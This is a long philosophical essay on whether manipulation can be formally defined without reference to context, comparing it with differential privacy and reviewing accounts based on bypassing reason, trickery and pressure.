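# Can manipulation be given a formal definition that does not depend on context?

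## Manipulation, thick concepts and context-free definitions

Philosophers usually distinguish manipulation from both rational persuasion and coercion, but they disagree about what else makes an influence manipulative. The disagreement now matters to engineers because AI systems converse with people and can change what they believe and do. Some properties of software have exact mathematical definitions, and a proof that a system has one of these properties holds for every user in every setting. Proving that a system does not manipulate people would require a definition of this kind, and it is not obvious that manipulation can be given one.

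A standard example comes from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026). Tonya, the target, plans to do Y. Irving, the influencer, wants her to do X instead and has already given her his reasons, without success. If he is unwilling to use force, he can still charm her so that she wants to please him, exaggerate the advantages of X, make her feel guilty for preferring Y, nag her until she gives in, or make her doubt her own judgement so that she relies on his. He can also make it plain that he will sulk and withdraw his friendship if she does Y. The entry lists ten such tactics, some with everyday names like "guilt trip", "gaslighting" and "emotional blackmail", and any of them could reasonably count as manipulation.

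Irving first tried rational persuasion, giving Tonya reasons and leaving her to weigh them. Exaggerating the advantages of X looks similar because it also gives her something to weigh, but the claims she weighs are false.

Manipulation must also be distinguished from coercion. Joseph Raz, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, held that coercion interferes with a person's options, whereas manipulation leaves the options alone and perverts the way the person decides. Michael Kligman and Charles Culver instead defined coercion as using incentives so strong that nobody could reasonably expect a rational person to resist them. If Irving threatens to burn down Tonya's house, he is coercing her by both tests. If he threatens to sulk, the tests seem to give different results. His threat looks like coercion by Raz's test, because it removes her option of doing Y and keeping him as a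 friend. But it isn't coercion by Kligman and Culver's test, because most people can put up with a sulking friend.

Recent writing on AI draws roughly the same distinctions. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) defines coercion as restricting a person's acceptable alternatives, persuasion as appealing openly to conscious deliberation, and manipulation as covertly undermining decision-making. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly describes manipulation as influencing someone towards a goal without their full awareness or understanding. Irving's nagging would not qualify under either description, since Tonya almost certainly notices it. But according to *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, current frameworks do not yet reliably distinguish manipulation from helpful support and legitimate persuasion when the influencer is an AI agent, meaning a system that acts on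 a user's behalf.

### What manipulation is, and when it is wrong

Not everyone will agree that all ten of Irving's tactics are manipulative, and for some of them the answer may depend on details that the story leaves out. If Y is seriously immoral, for example, Irving may not be manipulating Tonya when he makes her feel guilty for wanting to do it, because she ought to feel guilty. Here a moral fact about Y seems to affect whether the word "manipulation" applies, which makes it easy to confuse two questions that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes. The identification question is which influences are manipulative, and the evaluation question is when and why manipulation is wrong.

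A change to the story shows that the identification question and the evaluation question can have different answers. Suppose Tonya is a captured terrorist who has hidden a bomb in a city and plans to keep quiet until it explodes, and Irving is the interrogator who plays on her fears until she reveals where it is. Most people would say that he manipulated her, and many of them would also say that he was right to. They can answer "yes" to the identification question and "not in this case" to the evaluation question without being confused.

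A moralised definition could close the gap by stipulation. It would make manipulation wrong by definition, just as murder is by definition wrongful killing, so the interrogator either did wrong or did not manipulate. Few philosophers have wanted this. More hold either that manipulation is wrong *pro tanto*, meaning that there is always a reason against it which other considerations can outweigh, or that there is only a presumption against it, which some situations cancel altogether.

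An answer to one question still limits the possible answers to the other. If manipulation included every influence other than rational persuasion and coercion, and were always wrong, then giving people reasons would be the only legitimate way to influence them, which hardly anyone accepts. A formal definition of manipulation would answer the identification question, but a proof that a system meets the definition of "does not manipulate" would not settle whether manipulating would have been wrong in that case.

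### Thick and thin concepts

The identification question may already contain some evaluation. The philosopher Bernard Williams introduced the distinction between thin and thick concepts in 1985. A thin concept evaluates but describes little or nothing, so calling an act *bad* tells us almost nothing about what happened. A thick concept both evaluates and describes. Calling an act *selfish* is normally a criticism, but it fits only some bad acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* explains that a selfish agent must also give herself a certain priority over others. Williams described the use of thick concepts as guided by the world and also as guiding action. The facts settle whether a thick concept applies, and if it does, that often gives someone a reason to act.

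If manipulation is a thick concept, it picks out a kind of influence and marks it as bad in some respect. Someone who could sort cases correctly without knowing that calling an influence manipulative counts against it would then not fully grasp the concept. Jongepier and Klenk (2022), in *Online manipulation*, set out this possibility without endorsing it, and add that whether the concept is thick is largely independent of whether people may ever manipulate. Manipulation could be bad by definition even if its badness is sometimes outweighed, as perhaps it is for the interrogator. The claim that the concept is thick is therefore weaker than a moralised definition. Philosophers also dispute whether the evaluative part of a thick concept can be separated from the descriptive part, leaving a neutral description that covers exactly the same cases.

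Proofs about manipulation depend heavily on that neutral description, because their conditions must be stated in terms of quantities, events and probabilities.

### A formal definition: differential privacy

Differential privacy shows what a successful formal definition looks like when the subject is something people care about for moral reasons. It concerns datasets about people, from which someone wants to publish statistics without exposing anyone. Dwork, McSherry and colleagues, in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*, started from a trusted server that holds the data and had it add random noise to the true answer before returning it. In the form now usual, the definition requires that for every pair of neighbouring datasets D and D′, and for every set S of possible outputs,

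Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

M is the procedure that turns a dataset into a published output, and it must involve some randomness. D and D′ are datasets that differ in a single record; for example, only one might include Tonya's data. S can be any set of outputs, such as all those that would lead an insurer to turn Tonya down. Pr[M(D) ∈ S] is the probability that running M on D produces an output in S. e is about 2.718, and ε (epsilon) is a number, zero or larger, that sets the largest factor by which the presence of Tonya's record may multiply that probability. δ (delta) is a small amount of slack added to the resulting limit. Because D and D′ can swap places, the inequality also limits how much her record can lower the probability. If ε and δ were both zero, the output could not depend on the data at all, and the published statistics would be worthless.

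The simplest worked case is a survey technique called randomised response. A researcher asks people whether they did something illegal last week. Each respondent flips a coin in private. If it lands tails, they answer truthfully. If it lands heads, they flip again and say "yes" for heads or "no" for tails, whatever the truth is.

If the true answer is yes, the respondent says "yes" with probability 3/4 (1/2 from the truthful branch plus 1/4 from the random branch). If the true answer is no, only the random branch can produce a "yes", with probability 1/4. The ratio of these probabilities is 3. For the answer "no", the two probabilities swap and the ratio is again 3. So e^ε = 3, which gives ε = ln 3, or about 1.10. The bound holds without slack, so δ = 0.

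So hearing Tonya say "yes" can multiply the odds that she did it by at most 3. An observer who put the chance at 10% (odds of 1 to 9) before her answer should now put it at 25% (3 to 9). The researcher can still estimate how many people in the group did it. If p is the true share, the expected share of "yes" answers is 1/4 + p/2, so a survey in which 40% say "yes" points to a true share of about 30%.

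That calculation did not depend on what the question was, who Tonya is, or what the observer knows from elsewhere. The ε values also add across questions, so if the researcher asks a second question with fresh coins, the combined ε is 2 ln 3, about 2.20, and the combined factor is at most 9. Someone might understandably want a similar definition of manipulation, perhaps one that bounds how far a system can shift what people choose.

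### What the definition leaves to its user

Even so, the inequality can't be used to decide a case until someone has set ε and δ and defined "neighbouring". These are parameters, which a formal definition leaves for its user to specify.

Differential privacy comes in degrees, set by ε, and *Balancing the privacy-utility trade-off* (2026) reports that difficulty in choosing a meaningful value has often held back adoption. *A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data* (2025) found that organisations use widely varying values, and cites a view that anything below 10 is acceptable. At ε = 10 the permitted factor is about 22,000, compared with 3 in the coin-flipping survey. The same framework calls for a precise account of when ε counts as "small", since at large values the term "differential privacy" can suggest a protection that is no longer there.

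The danger is easier to see with δ. Suppose a procedure picks one person at random from a dataset of n people and publishes that person's full record. This procedure satisfies the inequality with ε = 0 and δ = 1/n, so δ has to be far smaller than 1/n to exclude such procedures.

The mathematics also does not determine what may differ between D and D′. The privacy unit is whatever the guarantee protects, and *Practitioners' Perspectives on a Differential Privacy Deployment Registry* (2025) gives as examples a person, a household, a single event, and everything one user did in a day. If the unit is a single event, a film service could hide whether you watched any particular film and still reveal that you love westerns. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) calls the choice of unit a "critical modeling decision". It also distinguishes adding or removing a record from replacing one record with another,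 and treats the replacement rule as about twice as strong.

### Three things "context-free" can mean

When people ask whether manipulation has a context-free definition, they could have any of three things in mind:

- The definition contains no evaluative words, such as "wrongful", "inappropriate" or "bad".
- The definition gives the same verdict on an influence whoever the audience is and whatever the setting.
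- The definition has no parameters, so its user has nothing to fill in.

A concept can be purely descriptive and still apply differently in different contexts. "Tall", for example, describes only height, but a man of 1.85 metres is tall in most offices and short on a professional basketball team.

An evaluative standard, however, could be the same in every context. Kant held that lying is always wrong, whoever the listener is and whatever is at stake. "Wrong" is an evaluative term, and even someone who thinks Kant was mistaken can find his position coherent. So showing that manipulation is evaluative would not by itself show that it varies with context. Some thick concepts do seem to vary. How offensive a remark has to be before it is rude may depend on the company, and what counts as generous may depend on whether money or time is being given.

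Parameters raise a separate issue, because a formal definition can leave values for someone to choose. The inequality that defines differential privacy contains no evaluative words, and once someone has fixed ε, δ and the neighbouring relation, a procedure either satisfies it or does not, for every audience. But whoever chooses those parameters may well be making a value judgement about how much exposure is too much. Parameters can also account for differences in context. What counts as "tall" depends on the setting, while "taller than 95% of the members of group G" is exact and no longer depends on the setting once G is specified. A parameter for the audience might do the same for a concept that varies with the audience, provided someone can say how to set it.

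### The argument against a context-free definition

The strictest reading combines all three, so that a definition is context-free if we can use it without knowing who the target is, what the setting is, or whose standards apply. The case against such a definition of manipulation has four premises.

1. Whether an influence is manipulative depends on a standard for influencing people well.
2. That standard varies with the audience and the setting.
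3. No fixed, non-evaluative description captures how it varies.
4. A context-free formal definition has only such a description to work with.

Therefore, no context-free formal definition matches the concept of manipulation.

Several accounts of manipulation suggest the first premise. Robert Noggle proposed in 1996 that beliefs, desires and emotions are subject to norms or ideals, and that manipulating people means trying to make theirs fall short. Marcia Baron treats manipulativeness as a vice of excess that concerns how much someone tries to influence others, by what means and for what ends. Her example of the opposite vice is a host who says nothing and lets a drunk guest drive home. On either account, someone with no idea how people ought to influence one another could not identify manipulators.

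People accept in one setting what they resent in another, and this is the natural evidence for the second premise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions cases where manipulation may not be wrong at all, such as when a play works on the audience's emotions or a game involves misdirection. Patricia Greenspan holds that when manipulation is wrong, its wrongness depends on the terms of the relationship between the two people, and those terms differ between friends, rivals, and doctors and their patients. These examples are about when manipulation is wrong, so they support the premise only if the standard for whether an influence is manipulative shifts in the same way.

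Variation across contexts would not by itself rule out a formal definition. Who counts as "tall" varies from group to group, but anyone with a table of heights can write down how. The third premise is that no such table exists for manipulation. It draws on John McDowell's argument about evaluative concepts in general. He imagined an outsider who does not share a community's moral outlook, and doubted that this person could learn to predict which new cases the members would apply one of their moral terms to. If the outsider cannot, a likely reason is that the cases have nothing in common that can be stated in neutral words. Roberts (2011) discusses this feature as "shapelessness" in *Shapelessness and the Thick*.

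The fourth premise is about formal definitions. Once ε and δ have values and neighbouring datasets are defined, the inequality for differential privacy involves only datasets, outputs and probabilities. A similar definition of manipulation, with no parameter for the audience or for anyone's standards, would have to classify influences by similarly neutral features.

"Matches" in the conclusion means agreeing with the concept on every case. Even if all four premises are true, there could be a definition that covers only some manipulative tactics or that gets most cases right.

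## Manipulation as influence that bypasses or damages reasoning

Philosophers contrast manipulation with rational persuasion, so many define manipulation by its effect on the target's reasoning. Lawrence Stern wrote in 1974 that manipulation means "subverting or by-passing another person's rational or moral capacities" to get some result. In *An Elusive Concept*, Cohen (2025) thinks this is still the most popular account of what sets manipulation apart.

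An influence bypasses a person's reasoning if it works without engaging that reasoning, and subverts it if it works by making the reasoning go wrong. Neither description refers to right or wrong conduct, so if one of them fit the cases we call manipulation, it might supply the morally neutral wording that a formal definition needs.

### Influence without deliberation

On the strictest version, manipulating people means changing what they do without any input from their deliberation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with the popular idea of subliminal advertising, in which a message such as "Drink Coke" affects people's behaviour without their thinking about it. Real subliminal messages are almost certainly far weaker than this, as are hypnosis and conditioning. But if subliminal advertising did work this way, it would be hard to deny that the advertiser was manipulating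 people. *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* (Gorin 2014) gives another example, from Alfred Mele. A dean wants an academic called Beth to work harder, and hires psychologists who brainwash her into wanting to and erase the values that held her back.

Eric Cave described a less exotic kind of influence, which he called "motive manipulation". It works by engaging motives that operate unconsciously, which he distinguished from a person's "concerns", or conscious attitudes in favour of something. In his example, a man has grudgingly agreed to go to a play with a friend. Halfway to the theatre, he triggers her compulsion to check the stove, she turns back, and they miss the opening, as he intended.

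Cave did not claim that all manipulation works like this, and a definition restricted to such cases would leave out all ten tactics that Irving could use on Tonya. If he makes her feel guilty about preferring Y, the guilt affects her decision through her thoughts about Y and about herself. If he nags her, she may well weigh another week of nagging against what she would lose by doing X.

Some manipulation depends on the target's reasoning. Gorin imagines a presidential candidate, Jones, who needs the votes of religious conservatives. Jones is very sceptical about God and Scripture, but he quotes the Bible at public appearances so that these voters will think he is like them. For this to work, they have to notice the references, infer that he shares their outlook, and treat that as a reason to vote for him. Jones is plausibly manipulating them, but he isn't bypassing their reasoning, because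 the tactic wouldn't work on a voter who couldn't draw the inference.

### Influence by anything other than reasons

One way to repair the definition is to loosen "bypassing" to mean influencing someone by non-rational means, whether or not they also deliberate. Raz's remark that manipulation perverts the way a person decides suggests this version. Tonya may think hard about X and Y, but if guilt or exhaustion determines which she chooses, something other than a reason has affected her decision.

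This covers guilt trips and much nagging, but also many things that nobody minds. Cohen mentions smiling at a clerk when you reach the desk and dressing smartly for a job interview. Both are attempts to get better treatment without offering an argument. One smart outfit is hardly evidence of what a candidate is like on an ordinary working day, yet most people would call it appropriate, not manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds graphic pictures of the harms of smoking, which may move smokers who learn nothing new from them.

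Cohen also points out that speech works partly by non-rational means. "Go on, do as you said!" can be an order, a plea or a taunt, depending on the speaker's tone of voice, and tone is not a premise in an argument. If non-rational influence were enough for manipulation, all language would be manipulative. This argument isn't decisive, since a listener could treat the tone as evidence of what the speaker means. But a definition would then need to distinguish tones that are evidence from those that influence the listener without being evidence.

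Someone could accept these results and call smiling at the clerk harmless manipulation. "Manipulation" would then be a morally neutral word, and a chatbot that greeted its users warmly would count as a manipulator. We would still want to know what separates harmless manipulation from the objectionable kind.

A better response may be to stop treating emotion as the opposite of reason. Fear is a sensible reaction to a real danger, and a smoker who knows the statistics but feels nothing may be responding to them less well than one who finds the picture frightening. If appeals to fitting emotions count as rational persuasion, the picture is no longer a problem. But Irving also uses fear, picking out something about Y that Tonya fears and heightening that fear until she changes her mind. To distinguish him from a health campaigner, we have to say that smokers should be that afraid and Tonya should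 not. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, asking which emotional appeals are manipulative comes close to asking the question that "bypassing reason" was supposed to answer. Measuring how frightened Tonya is would not show how frightened she ought to be.

### The surgeon's choice of words

The same difficulty arises with influences that contain only accurate information. A surgeon explaining the risks of an operation can say that 90% of patients survive it or that 10% die. The two statements describe the same odds, but some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose the operation if they hear the first. This is called a framing effect, and Gorin cites research on it from 1993.

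The surgeon can't avoid choosing a frame, because even if she gives both figures, one has to come first. Some defenders of nudges rely on this point. "Nudge" is Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein's term for a subtle, non-coercive influence that someone deliberately introduces to get people to make better choices, such as placing the healthier food at eye level in a cafeteria. Some food has to go at eye level, so these defenders argue that a manager who deliberately puts the salad there isn't manipulating anyone.

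The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that although people are always subject to some non-rational influence, this does not by itself entitle anyone to use it deliberately. It gives the example of a man on his way to a job interview in a crowded subway car. He is bound to bump into other passengers, but that doesn't excuse deliberately bumping a rival for the job out of the door just as it closes.

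I think this reply defeats the defence as stated, but it doesn't show that the surgeon is manipulating her patient.

The man on the subway wrongs his rival by making him late for the interview, not merely by bumping him on purpose. Nobody would object if he had leaned the other way on purpose to steady someone who was falling. The story is also about which actions are legitimate, which belongs to the evaluation question, whereas the dispute over nudges is partly about which influences are manipulative.

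Intention may be part of what makes a choice of frame manipulative. A surgeon who says "90% survive" because the hospital's leaflet puts it that way isn't trying to steer anyone. Another surgeon might choose the phrase deliberately, either to calm a patient who is panicking about a small risk or to fill her operating list. Her words and the psychological mechanism would be the same in both cases. Philosophers have not agreed on which mechanisms make a nudge manipulative, perhaps because the mechanism alone doesn't determine whether a nudge is manipulative.

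Parmer (2023) argues in *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence* that people can reason well while being nudged. Many of the mental shortcuts that nudges rely on are good rules for reasoning, and people can set them aside when they see a better way to reason. This leads Parmer to a different worry, that designers can rely on people to guide themselves competently towards the designers' ends. If that is manipulation, it exploits good reasoning and need not damage it.

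### Making people respond worse to reasons

A third version concerns the effect on the target's reasoning. Jason Hanna suggested in 2015 that manipulation, or at least some types of it, is the intentional use of non-rational means that affect the target's deliberation "for the worse". Massimo Renzo, writing in 2025, holds that manipulators intentionally interfere with people's efforts to respond adequately to their reasons, in order to make them fall short. People can fall short by failing to do what they have reason to do, or by doing it for the wrong reason. Renzo's version doesn't mention non-rational means.

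This gives plausible answers in many of the earlier cases. The picture of a smoker's lungs isn't manipulative if it helps smokers give the danger its proper weight. Jones manipulates his voters because he leads them to rely on a likeness that doesn't exist. The interview suit is probably harmless, since an interviewer who expects everyone to dress up can allow for it. Nagging is harder to classify because it gives Tonya a new reason to do X, which is that Irving will stop, and she may be responding to that reason well when she gives in.

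In an example from Gorin, a doctor uses the discouraging frame. Ms Jackson is ninety and probably has no more than six months to live. She wants an expensive treatment for an ailment that isn't threatening her life, and she believes that no attempt to improve her health or extend her life is futile. Her doctor has already decided not to provide it, but he doesn't want to hurt her by saying why. So he tells her that 10% of patients do not survive the treatment, and she "refuses" it. If he had said that 90% survive, she would have kept demanding it. He says nothing false about the risk, but he gets her to decide against her own values.

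The same trick can help people act on their values. Gorin also imagines a severely depressed patient who struggles to make the decision that her considered judgements support, and a doctor who uses a framing effect to get her to make it. He thinks the doctor manipulates her and does nothing wrong. Hanna's phrase "for the worse" fits this case poorly, because the patient's decision gets better. Renzo could say that the patient does the right thing for the wrong reason. But that may also be true of someone who carries on with a difficult task because a colleague patted her on the shoulder, which is Cohen's example of influence that plainly isn't manipulative. Renzo can answer that the colleague didn't intend her to fall short, but the doctor doesn't seem to have intended that for the patient either.

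Gorin argues that the process of influence is what makes it manipulative, even if the target's own reasoning is flawless. He later described this process as one that "deliberately fails to track reasons". In one of his cases, someone plans to tell you an enormous lie in two months. To earn your trust, he spends those months giving you sensible advice and sound arguments, but he has to leave the country before he can tell the lie. You were right to follow the advice, but if you later read his journal, you could reasonably conclude that he had been manipulating you. One might object that he was only preparing to manipulate you. If Gorin is right, though, nobody could discover the manipulation by examining your reasoning, because nothing went wrong with it.

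Under Gorin's full definition, which Cohen quotes, someone who influences another person deliberately and without coercion is a manipulator if they meet any one of four conditions. Some of the conditions concern motives, so even excellent advice can be manipulative. Cohen tests this with David, who wants to date a friend of Dina's. Dina asks David whether she should go to a party, and he truthfully tells her about people there who would be useful for her to meet, while hoping that she will bring her friend. Cohen thinks this isn't manipulation, but thinks it is in a second version, where Dina is interested in David and he approaches her and gives the same advice with the same hope.

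Cohen concludes that the definition is indeterminate because it doesn't specify which condition to use. That doesn't seem quite right. If any one condition is enough, then by this definition David is clearly a manipulator in both conversations, which Cohen considers wrong for the first. The example is more useful for showing what Cohen thinks changes the answer. David's advice is the same both times, but who started the conversation and how Dina feels about him are different. If Cohen's judgements are correct, they support the premise that the standard varies with the setting. They support it more directly than Greenspan's point about relationships does, because they concern what manipulation is rather than when it is wrong. But they are one philosopher's intuitions about invented people, and not everyone will share them.

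### Which reasons count

Hanna and Renzo also need to say which reasons they mean, because philosophers recognise several kinds, and in Ms Jackson's case these may favour different choices. Her subjective reasons, which come from her own beliefs and values, favour the treatment, so the doctor made her respond to them worse. Her prudential reasons, which concern what is good for her, are less clear, because a treatment that one patient in ten does not survive may not be worth the risk when the ailment isn't killing her. There may also be a moral reason to refuse, because the treatment is scarce and someone younger or healthier would benefit from it more. If that reason is decisive, the doctor steered her towards what she ought to do, but without getting her to think about the other patient.

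Defining manipulation as leading someone away from her subjective reasons avoids telling her what to value, but Gorin's case of Jacques raises a difficulty. Jacques is convinced that his life would not be worth living if God did not exist. His cousin James, who will inherit his money, presents him with the most powerful arguments against God's existence, intending that Jacques kill himself, and Jacques does. Jacques reasoned well by his own standards, so to say that James led him away from his reasons, we have to appeal to objective reasons, which exist whether or not he recognises them. One might be that a life without God can still be worth living, but that is a claim about value, and no description of how Jacques's mind works would establish it.

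### What a formal version would need

A formal definition based on the third version would need a model of the target's reasoning and a standard for when that reasoning works well. The model would be descriptive, specifying how likely the target is to make each choice given what the influencer says or does. Suppose that patients of a certain kind agree to an operation 80% of the time after hearing "90% survive" and 60% of the time after hearing "10% die". A researcher could establish those figures without any view about surgery or manipulation. But the figures might be quite different for patients who work with statistics all day, so even the descriptive part needs information about the target.

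Assuming that everyone reasons perfectly would remove that dependence, but the definition would then overlook influence that works on real people. Dowding and Oprea, in *Manipulation in Politics and Public Policy* (2024), object that many philosophical accounts ignore how far actual people fall short of the rational ideal. An ideally rational patient would give the same answer whichever statement she heard. A definition that modelled every patient this way would not count a surgeon as manipulative, even if the surgeon's choice of words regularly changed what real patients decided.

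The standard is a norm, though part of it can be stated exactly. Since the two statements describe the same odds, good reasoning should lead to the same decision after either one. In the invented example, at least 20% of the patients would decide differently depending on which statement they heard, so their reasoning falls short by this rule. But the rule does not determine which statement leads them to the wrong decision, because that depends on their values. "10% die" puts a patient off a choice she has reason to make if her values favour the operation, while "90% survive" is the problem if they don't. A formal definition could include a reference deliberator, an imagined person who reasons well from the same information, but whoever writes the definition would still have to decide what this person cares about.

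Shorter definitions combine the same two components. *Defining Manipulation* (2025) proposes that manipulation is influence that does not respect its victim's "capacity for reflective and deliberative choice". Psychologists can study this capacity, but what counts as respecting it is a normative question.

The strict version comes closest to avoiding norms. It defines manipulation as influence that reaches the target's behaviour by a route that avoids deliberation, and we could identify such influence with a sufficiently good causal model of the mind. But it excludes guilt trips, nagging and Jones's speeches. The third version includes more of what people call manipulation, but it needs a standard for reasoning well. This is not yet a moral standard for influencing people, since we can judge that a patient misjudged a risk without judging that her surgeon did anything wrong.

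## Manipulation as influence that breaks norms of persuasion

Trickery accounts define manipulation by what the influencer is trying to do, since bad reasoning in the target is not enough for manipulation. On these accounts, manipulating people means trying to trick them into a faulty state of mind, such as a false belief or a fear out of proportion to the danger.

### Iago and Othello

In *Manipulative Actions*, Noggle (1996) compares beliefs, desires and emotions to levers, each with an ideal setting. A belief should be true, and people should attend to it only if it is relevant to the situation. A desire should match what the person thinks she has most reason to do. An emotion should suit the situation and draw attention to what matters most in it. On his account, acting manipulatively means trying to move one of these levers away from its ideal setting.

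A person can manipulate someone with true statements. In one of Noggle's cases, two people are competing for the affection of a third, and one of them is a chemist who tends to ruminate about his work over dinner. His rival mentions a new finding in chemistry, knowing that the chemist will go on about it and annoy the person they both want to impress. The chemist may be grateful for the news, but on Noggle's account his rival has manipulated him by distracting him from what matters at the dinner.

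The best-known manipulator in this literature is Shakespeare's Iago, who wants Othello to believe that his wife Desdemona is sleeping with Cassio. Iago drops hints and draws attention to her handkerchief, which has turned up in Cassio's possession. Othello comes to hold a false belief, focuses on evidence that shows nothing, feels unwarranted jealousy, and eventually murders Desdemona. Iago knows throughout that the evidence is worthless, so by Noggle's account he manipulates Othello's beliefs and emotions.

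Claudia Mills gave a narrower account in 1995. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes her, manipulators offer "bad reasons, disguised as good", and know that they are bad. The handkerchief fits this account exactly, but Othello's rage fits less well, because Iago also provokes his anger directly, which isn't the same as offering him a reason. Noggle similarly objects that some manipulators change desires or emotions without trying to persuade anyone.

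Keith Dowding asked what honest persuasion in a democracy requires. *Manipulation in Politics* (Noggle 2021) lists Dowding's four conditions. Persuaders must offer only reasons that they themselves accept, and they must be trying to learn the truth or reach an agreement with the other person. Any emotion they express must be genuine, and any emotion they arouse in someone else must have the same grounds as their own. A politician would break this last condition by making voters fear immigrants as criminals when his own fear is that immigrants will vote for the other party. Iago fails all four conditions, since he doesn't believe in the affair and only pretends to be Othello's friend.

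Dowding's conditions are meant to guarantee that an attempt at persuasion is neither manipulative nor coercive, but they don't imply that everyone who breaks them is a manipulator. A doctor with no religious beliefs might tell a devout patient that her church permits transplants. He doesn't accept that reason himself, but his advice could be honest. Someone trying to prove that a system never manipulates might still accept conditions like Dowding's, even though they would also exclude some harmless influence.

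Barnhill, in *You're Too Smart to Be Manipulated By This Paper*, thinks Noggle's account is nearly right but too broad. In one of her fictional cases, a political adviser tells a president that policies which look tough, including invading a country, will get him re-elected. The adviser knows that the president is moved by self-interest far more than he should be. Barnhill thinks this is only advice, but that it would be manipulation if the vice-president got the same result by flattering the president's image of himself as a cowboy.

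To separate these cases, Barnhill requires that the target fall short of an ideal in a way that is typically not in the target's self-interest, or is likely not to be "in the present context". The word "typically" allows for manipulation that benefits people, such as when a nurse flirts with a stubborn patient to get him to take his heart medicine. Othello's case easily meets the new condition. Barnhill also excludes plain lying and intimidation, and admits that these exclusions may seem ad hoc. Noggle's theory is nearly the same, but he counts lying, a very common tactic, as manipulation.

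### Whose ideals?

In the play it doesn't matter whose ideals we use, because Othello's jealousy is unwarranted by Iago's standards and by any reasonable standard. But a definition has to specify whose ideals count, and Noggle considers three possibilities.

If manipulation is influence that violates certain ideals, a definition must say whose ideals count. Noggle thinks objective ideals are unpromising, because reasonable people disagree about whether a situation calls for anger or only annoyance, and nobody has a procedure for deciding which facts are relevant to a decision. The target's own ideals are another option, but an influencer may not know them. Noggle chooses the influencer's ideals for the target. This makes manipulation parallel to lying, which depends on what the liar believes and not on what is true. It also means that people can tell when they are acting manipulatively, and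 Noggle thinks it makes little sense to prohibit something that people can't tell they are doing. Jason Hanna, by contrast, favours an objective standard.

The two standards give different results if Iago is sincere. Suppose he believes that Desdemona is having an affair, considers the handkerchief good evidence of it, and thinks any husband in Othello's position ought to be furious. He drops the same hints, and Desdemona is still innocent. This Iago isn't manipulating Othello by the influencer's standard, because he is trying to move Othello towards the beliefs and emotions he thinks Othello should have, but he is manipulating him by an objective standard, because the belief he deliberately induces is false and the jealousy is unwarranted.

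Many people would probably side with Noggle here and call the sincere Iago a disastrous friend. Other cases make his standard look too lenient. Noggle accepts that a sincere racist who stirs up racial fear is not acting manipulatively, though he may be doing something worse. He says the same of children who sulk because they honestly think their wishes matter more than other people's.

Guilt trips are a harder test of the influencer's standard. In Barnhill's example, Janice has booked a holiday in Brazil, and her father Mike spends a weekend telling her that he and her mother will be sick with fear. She feels guilty and cancels. Barnhill calls this manipulation, but to reach that result she has to stipulate that Mike himself thinks the guilt is excessive. If he thinks Janice deserves to feel that way, the same remarks would not be manipulative. People who lay guilt trips may often think the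 other person deserves the guilt, and if so, many of them would not count as manipulators under this standard.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Barnhill suggests that we use the word "manipulation" inconsistently on this question. If so, no single standard will match every ordinary judgement, and whoever writes a formal definition will have to choose one.

### An influencer's ideal in symbols

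The choice makes a large difference to what a definition can include. Noggle describes Smith, who makes Jones very angry about something. To know whether Smith acted manipulatively, we need to know how angry Smith thinks Jones should be, how angry he thinks Jones already is, and how angry he expects to make him. Noggle does not use symbols, but we could call these amounts a*, a and a′ and put them on a scale from 0 to 10. Smith is then acting manipulatively if he intends a change for which

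|a′ − a*| > |a − a*|

The vertical bars mean the size of the difference, so the condition is that Smith intends to leave Jones further from the ideal than he found him. Suppose Jones's anger is at 2 and Smith thinks it should be at 5. If Smith deliberately raises it to 9, the gap grows from 3 to 4, and this is manipulation. If he deliberately raises it to 6, the gap shrinks to 1 and the condition isn't met, even though Smith is making Jones angrier than he thinks is right. Someone might want a condition that covers the second case too.

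The inequality contains no evaluative words, so any evaluation goes into a*. The dispute over whose ideals count is about who sets that number. By the influencer's standard, a* is how angry Smith thinks Jones should be, which a psychologist could in principle discover without judging when anger is appropriate. By an objective standard, a* is how angry Jones really should be, and no study of Smith or Jones would reveal it. So the influencer's standard seems to let us accept that manipulation depends on norms while keeping the definition descriptive.

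The inequality works less well when no single person is the influencer. A campaign advertisement may be the work of dozens of people, some of whom may believe its message while others think it is rubbish. Noggle asked in 2021 whether the verdict should then depend on the majority, the person who made the final decision or the person who delivers the message. Without an answer, the inequality can't be evaluated in such cases.

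### Pressure without trickery

Some manipulators don't try to mislead anyone. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King gave an example in 1986 that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes. A physician makes it clear that he will be upset if his patient doesn't take a medically necessary drug. The patient isn't convinced that taking it is best, but he agrees because he feels intimidated and wants a better relationship with the doctor. He could have refused without overwhelming difficulty, so this isn't coercion, but it isn't rational persuasion either. Faden, Beauchamp and King count such in-between cases as manipulation.

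Emotional blackmail is similar. In Klenk's example from *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Mark, a horrible cook who takes rejection badly, tells his wife Carola that he will hurt himself if she doesn't eat his food. If he means it, Carola's belief about what will happen is true, her alarm is appropriate, and she may be right to conclude that she should eat. Mark doesn't seem to be trying to make any of her beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of an ideal, yet most people would say he is manipulating her.

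Noggle's 1996 account does cover some pressure. In his example, Hansel and Gretel take turns choosing where to eat, and it is Gretel's turn. Hansel sulks so that her sympathy will make his preference seem more important than it should on her night. But suppose Gretel weighs their preferences correctly and gives in because dinner with a sulking Hansel would be miserable. She has then responded sensibly to an unpleasant fact that Hansel created, and Noggle's explanation no longer applies.

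Pressure accounts place manipulation on a scale between rational persuasion, which exerts no pressure, and coercion, which exerts the most. An account based only on pressure would miss manipulation that works by deception, such as Iago's, since he does not penalize Othello for trusting his wife. Most writers who discuss manipulative pressure claim only that some manipulation works through pressure.

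The obvious fix is to define manipulation as either trickery or pressure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this doesn't explain what the two have in common. That is a fair objection to a philosophical theory, but it matters less for a formal definition, because a definition that joins two exact conditions with "or" is still exact.

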